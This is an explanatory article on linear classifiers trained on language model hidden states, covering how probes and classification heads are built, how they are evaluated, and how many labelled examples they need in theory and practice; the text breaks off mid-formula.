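# Linear classifiers on language model hidden states: how much data they need and how well they carry over to newer models

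## How a language model's hidden states are turned into a classifier

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, most often by estimating which word or fragment comes next. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that contain a lot of information about the text, such as its topic, whether it is grammatical, and whether it looks like spam. A developer can therefore build a text classifier, which sorts texts into classes, with much less work by taking one of these lists and training a single small layer, called a linear head, to convert it into a score for each class.

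The design is simple and takes little compute. Engineers use it to filter messages, and researchers use it to find out what a model's hidden states encode. It is less clear how many labelled examples a classifier needs, or how long a trained classifier stays useful as developers update and replace the underlying language model.

### From text to hidden state

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model starts with one vector (a list of numbers) per token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new vector for every token, and an operation called attention brings information from other positions into each vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, written h, and the number of entries in it is the width, written d. The width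 is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters. The language model that supplies the hidden states is called the classifier's backbone.

A linear head takes one vector, but a language model produces many hidden states for each text, so the developer has to choose a layer and a rule for getting one vector from that layer's token vectors. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation for the Transformers software library, the model can return one set of vectors for its input and another for the output of each layer. A 20-token text in a 12-layer GPT-2 thus yields 13 × 20 = 260 hidden states, each with 768 entries.

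The last layer is the usual default, though not always the best choice. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, placed linear classifiers at many depths of image recognition networks and found that the error almost always fell with depth. In ResNet-50, it fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. The pattern is less consistent in language models. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of six open models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the middle layers generally did best. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used fixed hidden states from different layers to find names in text. The second-to-last layer reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed names and false finds;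 100 is perfect) of 95.6, against 94.9 for the last layer. Joining the last four layers into one vector gave 96.1. The BERT experiment put a small recurrent network between the hidden states and the classification layer, so it is only indirect evidence about linear classifiers.

A plausible explanation is that the last layers of a language model specialise in predicting tokens, whereas the last layers of the image networks performed the same classification task that Alain and Bengio were measuring. In practice, people try several layers. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities, describes placing a classifier after each layer as typical, and Wang and colleagues kept the layer that scored best on held-out sentences.

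The next step is pooling, which reduces the hidden states of many tokens to one vector for the whole text. For GPT-2 and similar models, the natural choice is the last token's hidden state. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the last position is the only one with information from the entire text, as Thomas (2025) points out in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 23*. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so any position could serve. BERT puts a special classification token at the start of every input and uses that token's final hidden state. Devlin and colleagues, who introduced BERT, warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model has been fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task), because pre-training used it only to judge whether one passage follows another. This is a reason to be cautious about using it when the backbone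 stays fixed. A third common rule, mean pooling, averages the hidden states of all tokens entry by entry, which can obscure a short but informative passage in a long text.

Software processes texts in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The library's GPT-2 classifier uses the hidden state of the last token that is not padding. If the developer has not declared which token is the padding, the classifier uses the last position instead, and for shorter texts the head may then receive the hidden state of a padding token.

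### From hidden state to probability

The head itself is one line of algebra:

scores = Wh + b

W is a grid of weights with one row per class and one column per entry of h, and b holds one offset per class. Each class score is a weighted sum of the d entries of h plus that class's offset. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With two classes, a single row of weights w and a single offset b are enough. They give one score z, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps to a number between 0 and 1.

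Suppose that d is 3, that the classes are spam and not spam, and that the backbone has produced h = (2, −1, 0.5) for some message. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

- The spam row has weights (1, −0.5, 2) and offset −1. Its score is 2 + 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5.
- The not-spam row has weights (0.5, 1, −1) and offset 1. Its score is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5.

Since e^2.5 is about 12.18 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, the probability of spam is 12.18 / (12.18 + 1.65), or 0.88. The sigmoid form gives the same answer. Subtracting the second row from the first gives w = (0.5, −1.5, 3) and b = −2, so the score is 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88.

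Training fits the weights to labelled examples by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one example, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.13 if the message above is spam and 2.13 if it is not, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. For the sigmoid form, the slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)h, where p is the predicted probability of spam and y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. With a spam label, p − y is −0.12, so a training step of size 1 adds 0.12 × h = (0.24, −0.12, 0.06) to w and 0.12 to b, leaving the hidden state unchanged. The message's score rises from 2 to about 2.7, and its probability of being spam rises from 0.88 to 0.94.

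When the hidden states are fixed, training the classifier is a convex optimisation problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant α times the sum of the squared weights, and tune α on held-out data. This regularisation keeps the weights small, so that a few odd examples cannot push them to extreme values.

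### Which weights the training changes

Probes, sequence-classification heads and reward models all use this equation. They differ in how much of the network is open to training.

In a probe, training changes only W and b, and the backbone's weights stay fixed. The term comes from Alain and Bengio, who compared their probes to thermometers. A probe measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at one point in the network, and it must not influence the network, so they block the training signal from flowing back into the model. Their experiments were all on images, but they noted that a probe can be fitted to labels other than the ones the network was trained on. The grammar classifiers of Wang and colleagues are probes of this kind, and they apply one weight vector and a sigmoid to the last token's hidden state. Devlin and colleagues point out that fixing the backbone also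 saves computation, because a developer can do the heavy work of computing the hidden states once, store them, and then run many experiments that need little computation.

A sequence-classification head is trained together with the backbone. BERT is the best-known early example, though OpenAI's original GPT had already combined a few new parameters with fine-tuning of the whole model earlier in 2018. Classification with BERT required only one new set of weights, the matrix W, which has one row for each of the K classes and no offset. Training adjusted W and all of BERT's existing parameters (110 million in the smaller version, 340 million in the larger) at once. The larger version beat the previous best average on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, by 7.0 points.

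Hugging Face's software library now provides this design as ready-made classes. It describes BertForSequenceClassification as the BERT model with a linear layer on top of its pooled output, and GPT2ForSequenceClassification applies a linear layer to the last token's hidden state. Both classes can compute a cross-entropy loss for two or more labels, and they use squared error when there is only one, which suits predicting a quantity. A developer can turn either class into a probe by freezing the backbone so that only the linear layer trains.

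Some methods train a classifier together with part of the language model. Thomas, working through a textbook by Sebastian Raschka, replaced the output layer of a language model of width 768 with a two-class spam head. Training only the head, the last layer and the final normalisation step took 15 seconds and gave 95.67% accuracy on unseen messages. Training every layer took 42 seconds and gave 97.67%. Thomas repeats the name "linear probe" for the technique, and people do use the term that loosely, but a classifier that retrains part of the language model is not a probe in Alain and Bengio's sense.

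A reward model's head outputs a single score rather than classes. Developers use reward models to rate answers when training chatbots. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled with which one someone preferred. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation, the software loads a sequence-classification model with the number of labels set to 1 and computes a score r for each answer. It treats σ(r₁ − r₂) as the probability that the first answer is the preferred one. If the first answer was preferred, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. For scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability because only the difference matters, so the documentation recommends adding a small loss term that keeps the scores centred near zero. By default, training updates the whole model. Developers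 can instead train the score head along with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an otherwise frozen backbone.

In a probe, the labelled examples determine only the weights W and the bias b. If the backbone is trained too, the hidden states also change to suit the task, so a finding about how much data one setup needs may not hold for another.

### Measuring how well the classifier works

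A classifier can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on others, so developers split their labelled data. They fit the weights on a training set and use a separate test set to estimate performance on new texts. Choosing settings such as the layer or the regularisation strength requires a third set, the validation set, because picking the layer with the best test score would make that score overestimate performance on new texts.

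A classifier overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. It then usually scores higher on the training set than on the test set. Thomas's fully trained spam classifier reached 99.71% on its training set, 98.66% on the validation set and 97.67% on the test set, and Thomas suspects a little overfitting. Any overfitting was harmless here, since the test accuracy was still higher than that of the partly frozen version. Alain and Bengio were concerned about a more serious case. Some early layers of the image network Inception v3 produce a few million features, and other researchers had shown that very large networks can fit even random labels, in which case a probe would measure nothing. Their remedy was to reduce the number of features, for instance by keeping only a random subset. The view that linear heads need a lot of data comes from the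 same worry about too many weights.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is an incomplete measure of a classifier. In Thomas's example, 95% of the messages in a data set are legitimate, so a program that labels every message "not spam" is right 95% of the time but useless. The classifier's scores are more informative before they are converted into a yes or no. The table shows eight messages with invented scores.

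| Message | True class | Score for spam |
|---|---|---|
| A | spam | 0.95 |
| B | spam | 0.80 |
| C | not spam | 0.70 |
| D | spam | 0.60 |
| E | not spam | 0.40 |
| F | spam | 0.35 |
| G | not spam | 0.20 |
| H | not spam | 0.10 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Four spam and four legitimate messages make 16 pairs. Spam messages A and B each score above all four legitimate messages, D scores above three and F above two, so 13 of the 16 pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 0.81. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is chance. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the program that gives every message the same answer gets 0.5 however unbalanced the data are. Wang and colleagues prefer AUROC because some of their benchmarks are unbalanced and accuracy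 would have required them to fix a cut-off. On a set of Swedish sentences, their probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B reached 0.83, although it was trained only on English sentences. Using the probability that the same model assigns to each sentence as the score gave only 0.66.

Anyone who deploys a classifier has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which it reports the positive class. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that score at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the table catches three of the four spam messages and wrongly flags C, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false-positive rate to zero, but the classifier then catches only A and B. At 0.3 it catches all four spam messages and flags half of the legitimate mail. Accuracy is 75% in all three cases, so it doesn't reflect the trade-off between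 missing spam and flagging legitimate mail. On a service that handles a million legitimate messages a day, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 10,000 of them daily.

A classifier can rank messages correctly and still misclassify some of them at a given threshold. Thomas's first classifier gave a message about a $1000 cash prize a spam probability of 0.40 and a message about dinner plans 0.02. The order was right, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 both were classified as legitimate. Similarly, halving every score in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.81, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer catch any spam.

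## The argument from parameter count to data needs

A classifier with many adjustable numbers can match its training labels by accident. A linear head on a modern language model has thousands of such numbers, and its developer may have only a few hundred labelled texts. It is natural to conclude that these heads need a lot of data, and that they will need more as language models grow. Written out, the argument has four premises:

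1. A linear head for K classes has K(d + 1) parameters: d weights and one offset for each class.
2. With that many parameters, it can fit arbitrary labels on a small sample.
3. It therefore needs labelled examples in proportion to d before it works on new texts.
4. Newer language models have larger d.

If all of this holds, a classifier built on a newer model needs more labelled data than the same classifier built on an older one. The parameter count is simple arithmetic, and the claim about arbitrary labels follows from a theorem more than sixty years old. The step from these two points to data needs is much weaker, because the theory behind it concerns the hardest possible classification problem, and practical tasks such as spam filtering are rarely that hard.

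### Counting the parameters

With two classes a single score is enough, so the count drops from 2(d + 1) to d + 1.

| Length of the input vector (d) | One score | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 769 | 7,690 | 76,900 |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 40,970 | 409,700 |
| 16,384 | 16,385 | 163,850 | 1,638,500 |

The counts for 10 and 100 classes are slightly too high. Subtracting one class's row and offset from those of every class, including itself, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and sets that class's parameters to zero, so one row and its offset are redundant. At d = 4,096 and 100 classes, only 405,603 of the 409,700 parameters are independent.

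A classifier can have 16,384 inputs even if the language model isn't enormous. *Lookback Lens* (2024), a paper on detecting answers that depart from their source text, includes a classifier that reads four layers at once. Each layer's hidden state has 4,096 entries, which gives 16,384 inputs in total. The paper reports that 1,024 well-chosen features computed from the model's attention could work even better, so a longer input isn't necessarily more useful.

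The argument depends on the number of free parameters in training, which can be far smaller than the length of the input. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a hallucination detector that takes hidden states of 2,048 to 5,120 entries as input. Before fitting the head, the software projects the hidden states onto the k directions in which they vary most. The finished head is still a weighted sum of all d entries plus an offset, but training had only k + 1 free parameters instead of d + 1. *CHAIR* (2025) goes much further and fits a classifier with six weights and one offset to six features of each candidate answer. The K(d + 1) count applies to a head fitted directly to the full hidden state, which is the design considered here.

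### Why a linear head can fit any labels on a small sample

A linear head that outputs a single score splits the space of hidden states in two with a flat boundary. In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line, and one can count by hand the ways it can divide a few points.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to assign the four corners of a square to class A or class B. A straight line can produce 14 of these labellings. It can leave all four corners on the same side (2 labellings), cut off a single corner (8), or separate two neighbouring corners from the other two (4). In the remaining two labellings, each class consists of two diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line can separate the classes.

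Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the count for any number of points in any number of dimensions. For n points in d dimensions, a flat boundary can produce

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

labellings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. With n = 4 and d = 2, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a one-page proof that adds one point at a time. (Orhan's boundaries all pass through the origin, and allowing an offset is equivalent to adding one dimension.) Suppose a fifth point joins the four in the plane. Each of the 14 labellings that a line can produce on four points extends to the fifth in at least one way, because the line leaves the new point on one side or the other. If some line that produces the labelling also passes through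 the new point, shifting the line slightly can put the point in either class, so the labelling extends in two ways. This happens for 8 of the 14 labellings, so a line can produce 14 + 8 = 22 of the 32 labellings of five points. With six points, a line can produce half of the labellings, 32 of 64.

In high dimensions, the share stays at 100% up to a much larger n. Whenever n is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. This is because making a head output chosen scores for n texts means solving n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the equations are independent, a solution exists for any choice of scores.

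A head on a 4,096-entry hidden state can therefore fit any labelling of 1,000 texts, even one chosen by tossing a coin for each text. Perfect accuracy on those training texts would not show whether the hidden states carry any information about the classes.

The head is guaranteed to fit every labelling only up to 4,097 texts, but it can still fit most labellings well beyond that. At 8,194 texts, twice the number of parameters, it can fit exactly half of them. By Cover's formula, the chance that it can fit coin-toss labels drops abruptly around this point, from about 98% at 8,000 texts to about 1% at 8,400. Cover concluded that a linear classifier has a natural capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight, which agreed with earlier experiments by other researchers.

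When a linear classifier has many classes, its capacity grows with its total parameter count. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) studied the linear layer that a language model uses to pick its next token, with random vectors as inputs. The number of vectors for which the layer can store the right class grows in proportion to the width times the number of classes, which is the layer's parameter count, up to logarithmic factors.

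Cover's theorem requires only that the points be in general position. In the plane, this means that no three points lie on a line. In three dimensions, it also means that no four lie in a plane, and higher dimensions add similar conditions. Points drawn from a smooth random distribution satisfy this requirement with probability one, but real data can violate it. For example, if the same message appears twice with opposite labels, its hidden state is the same both times and no head can fit both labels. Hidden states also vary much more in some directions than in others, so a head can fit some labellings only with very large weights.

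Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, checked the prediction on real hidden states. Frank used 48 prompts, 24 on topics that are politically sensitive in China and 24 matched controls, and fitted a linear classifier with a fixed penalty on its weights to the last token's hidden state in Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model of width 4,096. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly at every layer tested. It did the same for prompts about food and technology. Frank then shuffled the labels 200 times, and from layer 3 onwards the classifier still reached 100% accuracy on its training prompts. The first result alone would have suggested that the model contains a detector of political sensitivity.

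### Measuring how well a probe fits random labels

Cover's theorem concerns points the head was trained on. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test in which a head can also do well on new sentences by memorising words alone.

The real task was to tag each word in a sentence with its part of speech, from a set of 45 tags. The probes read hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its hidden state and having learned that word's tag in training. It can be right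 about words that never occur in the training sentences only by chance.

Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the real accuracy minus the control accuracy. The table gives their results on held-out sentences, in percent. The nonlinear probes have one extra layer of units between the hidden state and the scores.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
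| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A plain linear head got 71.2% of the random tags right, which strongly supports the premise that linear heads can fit arbitrary labels. Its 45 rows of weights were enough to memorise a large part of a random assignment of tags to words. But the other probes' results give reason to doubt that capacity determines performance on real labels. The nonlinear probe with 1,000 units was much better at memorising, but it gained only 0.1 points on the real tags. Limiting the linear head to rank 10, so that all 45 rows are built from only ten directions, lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.2 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that all of their probes had more capacity than they needed.

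Hewitt and Liang also varied the training data, using 39,832, 4,000 or 400 sentences. For part-of-speech tagging, smaller training sets raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task. They took this to mean that the real task requires fewer examples than the random one. This is evidence against a fixed ratio of examples to parameters, because the same head on the same hidden states needed different amounts of data for different labels. On their second task, however, which was to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically, cutting the data reduced accuracy significantly.

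Some researchers dispute what control tasks show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task looks nothing like language. This objection is fair if the aim is to find out how much grammar a hidden state encodes, but it has little bearing on whether a linear head can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the hidden states. According to the paper, this avoids the search for probe settings that give high selectivity.

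Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting language models, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy, and *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites high scores on random control tasks as a reason not to rely on probe accuracy alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning the state occurs, which a probe could exploit, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes in the main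 analysis beat their controls. The real and control probes have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from the labels.

### What theory implies about the number of examples

Learning theory measures the capacity of a type of classifier by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points, arranged as favourably as possible, that the classifier can label in every possible way. A line in the plane can produce all 8 labellings of three points that are not in a straight line, but not all 16 labellings of any four points, so its VC dimension is 3. A linear head with one score and an offset has a VC dimension of d + 1, the same as its parameter count.

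The number of examples needed to learn reliably grows in proportion to this dimension. The standard bound is, up to a constant factor,

n ≈ (d + 1 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the trained head's error rate and that of the best possible linear head, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing this target. If a developer sets both to 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, and the formula gives 4,100 / 0.0025, or 1.64 million examples, at d = 4,096. It gives about 309,000 at d = 768 and about 6.6 million at d = 16,384. If some linear head makes no errors, ε replaces ε² (with an additional logarithmic factor in the guarantee), and the figure for d = 4,096 drops to about 82,000. The unknown constant makes the absolute numbers unreliable, but the proportionality to d is real and is the best theoretical support for the premise about data needs.

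However, the bound is for the worst case. This many examples are enough for any texts and labels, and there is at least one problem for which far fewer would not be enough, but a given developer's problem may not be like that.

Such a problem is easy to construct. Suppose a service receives only 4,097 different messages, all equally common, with hidden states in general position, and someone has decided by coin toss which of them count as spam. A developer who has seen the labels of 2,000 messages knows nothing about the labels of the other 2,097, and any classifier will get about half of those wrong. To bring the overall error below 5%, the developer has to see the labels of about nine tenths of the messages. With a wider hidden state, the same problem could be built from more messages, so the number of examples needed would grow with d. Actual spam is different because messages about cash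 prizes, for example, resemble each other, so a label on one is informative about the rest.

Cover studied a less extreme version of the question. When a head has few training examples, many different boundaries fit them, and these boundaries may classify a new point differently. Cover called such a point ambiguous. In the plane, a fifth point is ambiguous for 8 of the 14 labellings that a line can produce on the first four, the same 8 as in the proof above. For large d and random labels, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are two training examples per parameter. After that, the ambiguous share falls slowly, to a half at three examples per parameter and a ninth at ten. For a head with 4,097 parameters, that means 12,291 examples for a half and 40,970 for a ninth. In the abstract of the 1965 journal version, Cover also concludes that ambiguity is likely unless the training examples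 outnumber the capacity.

An ambiguous point can still be classified correctly, because training selects one boundary out of the many that fit, and it may select a good one. Cover stated that the analysis left out two things that could help. Points of the same category may bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes. Both are common in practice, but the coin-toss example has no bunching.

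Besides measuring accuracy on the training prompts, Frank used cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Accuracy on held-out prompts was about 50% (chance) with shuffled labels, but between 73% and 100% across eight models with the true labels. In the main version of the test, the classifier trained on five political topics and was tested on a sixth, so it could not succeed by remembering topics. On Qwen3-8B it reached 97.9% at its best layer after training on at most 46 prompts, roughly one for every 90 weights.

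The experiment was small, with only two to eight prompts in each test fold. Frank also chose the best layer after seeing the results, and carefully matched prompts are cleaner than real traffic. Even so, a head that strictly needed examples in proportion to d could not have produced these results. The third premise is therefore false as a claim about every classification task. It could still be true of many tasks that developers care about, but that would have to be measured.

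### When the logistic fit exists

Another result shows that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as d for the training procedure to have a solution. This result is easy to mistake for evidence about accuracy.

The loss that a probe minimises is convex, but a convex function may have no minimum. If some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, doubling all the weights and the offset leaves the boundary where it is and makes the probe more confident in every correct answer, which lowers the loss. With repeated doubling, the loss approaches zero without reaching it, and the weights grow without limit. Statisticians then say that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) defines the estimate as existing only if all of its components are finite. This requires the two classes to overlap in the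 training data.

Cover's theorem covers the case of balanced coin-toss labels. For large samples, the classes almost certainly overlap if there are more than two examples per input feature, and are almost certainly separable if there are fewer. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied labels that depend on the features, as they do in any useful classifier. They assumed that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that the true probability of each class follows the logistic formula. There is again a sharp threshold, but the fit needs more examples as the offset or the signal strength increases.

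If 90% of the labels belong to one class and the features carry no signal, the threshold is 0.255 features per example, or nearly four examples per feature. Candès and Sur checked this with simulated data sets of 4,000 examples. The fit existed in every run with a ratio below 0.24 and in none with a ratio above 0.28. The table converts these thresholds into numbers of examples.

| d | Head can fit every labelling, up to | Fit exists with balanced random labels, above about | Fit exists with 90% of random labels in one class, above about |
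|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 769 | 1,540 | 3,000 |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 8,190 | 16,100 |
| 16,384 | 16,385 | 32,770 | 64,300 |

Hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, but *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves a similar threshold for elliptical distributions, a broader family that includes the Gaussian, and for other models with two outcomes. The features may also be correlated in almost any way. Candès and Sur's threshold depends on the full width d, and it is the same whether the hidden states vary equally in all d directions or mostly in a handful of them, provided that they vary at least slightly in every direction.

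So the required number of examples is proportional to d, and a developer who fits a 4,096-entry hidden state without any penalty should expect trouble with 1,000 examples. The trouble is with the weights, and accuracy can improve even as that trouble worsens. A stronger signal makes the classes easier to tell apart, but it also raises the number of examples per feature needed for the fit to exist, and that number grows without limit as the signal does. If a flat boundary separates all spam from all legitimate mail, the fit never exists, however many messages the developer labels, but the classifier can still be perfect.

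The problem is also easy to fix by adding a penalty on large weights. This gives the loss a finite minimum at any sample size, because the penalty eventually outweighs the gain in confidence from larger weights. Both Frank's classifier and the one in *Grounding Probes* had such a penalty.

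## Why far fewer examples than parameters can be enough

The worst-case bound assumes nothing about where the two classes lie among the hidden states. With one simple assumption about this, we can calculate a linear head's accuracy directly. The number of examples it needs then depends on both d and how far apart the classes are.

### Two overlapping clouds

Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that the hidden states of spam form a cloud around some point m and those of legitimate mail form one around −m. Within each cloud, every entry of the hidden state varies independently around its mean, following a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Each hidden state is then h = ym + noise, where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

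The best head uses m as its weights and needs no offset. Its accuracy is Φ(|m|), where |m| is the length of m and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. For |m| = 3, this is 99.9%. But if all 4,096 entries contribute equally to that length, each has a mean of 3/64, or about 0.05, and a classifier that reads just one entry is right only 52% of the time.

A developer doesn't know m but can estimate it by averaging label times hidden state over n examples:

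w = (y₁h₁ + … + yₙhₙ) / n

Each term in the sum is m plus noise. Averaging leaves m as it is and reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 1/n in every direction. These small errors add up over d directions, so the squared length of w is about |m|² + d/n. On a new text, the correct class is ahead by about |m|² on average, and the text's own noise shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation equal to the length of w. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

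accuracy ≈ Φ(|m|² / √(|m|² + d/n))

For |m| = 3, the formula gives these accuracies:

| d | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 83% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 4,096 | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 16,384 | 59% | 75% | 96% |

At d = 4,096, a head with 41 weights per example is right 90% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 196 examples, or about 783 at d = 16,384, which is four times as many. So the third premise is correct about the proportionality in this model, but the ratio of examples to parameters is about 1 to 21 for 95% accuracy, and it depends heavily on |m|. At d = 4,096, reaching 95% takes about 2,140 examples if |m| is 2 but only 52 if |m| is 4. Frank's result, 97.9% accuracy from at most 46 prompts, would fit the formula if |m| were about 4.6.

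The proportionality also requires |m| and the noise to stay constant as the hidden state gets wider. If d grows from 4,096 to 16,384 and |m| grows from 3 to 4.2, 100 examples still give about 91% accuracy. If every new entry is as informative as the old ones, |m| doubles to 6 and accuracy rises to 99.5%, so a wider hidden state can need fewer examples.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) uses the same kind of model and shows that a single labelled example can be enough to classify unaltered inputs accurately. According to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the result assumes that m has length √d and that the noise has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). For d = 4,096, m has length 64 and the standard deviation could be 4. The separation is then 16 standard deviations, and the formula gives over 99.9% accuracy from one example. A head that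 must also withstand small, deliberate changes to every entry of the input needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d.

### Regularisation and margins

The averaging head is simpler than the probes people train, but logistic regression starts out as an averaging head. When all weights are zero, it predicts a probability of 0.5 for every text, so the first training step moves the weights in exactly the direction of the average above. A very strong penalty on the weights has a similar effect because it keeps them close to zero.

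With no penalty, training ends up somewhere else. On separable examples the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, analysed this boundary for the two-cloud model and proved that its error rate is at most

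exp(−C · n|m|⁴ / (n|m|² + d))

for some constant C. The fraction is the square of the expression inside Φ above, so the two heads depend on n, d and |m| in the same way, up to a constant. Cao and colleagues also proved lower bounds of the same form for Gaussian clouds, so the result isn't just a generous upper limit. Their proof does require d to be at least a constant times n². If that constant were 1, a head of width 4,096 would be covered only up to 64 examples.

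Another line of theory drops the Gaussian assumption and uses the margin, which is an example's distance from the boundary on the correct side. Suppose that no hidden state is longer than R and that a head classifies all n training examples correctly with a margin of at least γ. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new texts is at most

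c · [(R/γ)² · ln(enγ²/R²) + ln(e/δ)] / n

where c is a constant, e is about 2.718 and γ/R is at least 1/√n. The width d does not appear. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first bound of this kind in 1999, and the new one has the best possible dependence on the margin and the number of examples. A longer version allows some training examples to miss the margin.

The number of examples needed does not depend on the width d because a head with a large margin still classifies correctly when its scores change slightly. Suppose we randomly project the weights and hidden states onto k directions and round the result to a grid. If k is about (R/γ)² times a logarithmic factor, this changes the score by less than half the margin for most examples. The number of meaningfully different heads therefore depends on k, not d.

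Regularisation favours a wide margin. The soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, minimises the squared length of the weights, |w|², plus a loss for each training example whose score is on the wrong side of 1. An example with a score of exactly 1 lies at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so shorter weights mean a wider margin. The weight penalty in a logistic probe works in much the same way, so a penalised head of width 4,096 cannot use all of its capacity.

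But a margin bound can still depend on width through R. In the two-cloud model, the squared length of a hidden state is about d + |m|², so R grows from about 64 at d = 4,096 to about 128 at d = 16,384, even if the distance between the classes stays the same. A margin bound therefore helps only if the hidden states are short relative to the margin, which depends on how their variance is distributed.

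### Hidden states that vary in few directions

Let λ₁ to λ_d be the variances of the hidden states along d perpendicular directions, chosen so that movements along them are uncorrelated. The effective dimension is

D = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

For four directions with variances 4, 1, 1 and 0, the measure is 6² / 18 = 2. Equal variances would give 4, and variance in a single direction would give 1. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), which applies this measure to each layer of a language model, describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would produce the same spectrum of variances. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that a direction shared by all the vectors would dominate the result unless the average vector is subtracted first.

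If the variances of the noise differ, the accuracy of the averaging head becomes

accuracy ≈ Φ(|m|² / √(s²|m|² + (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)/n))

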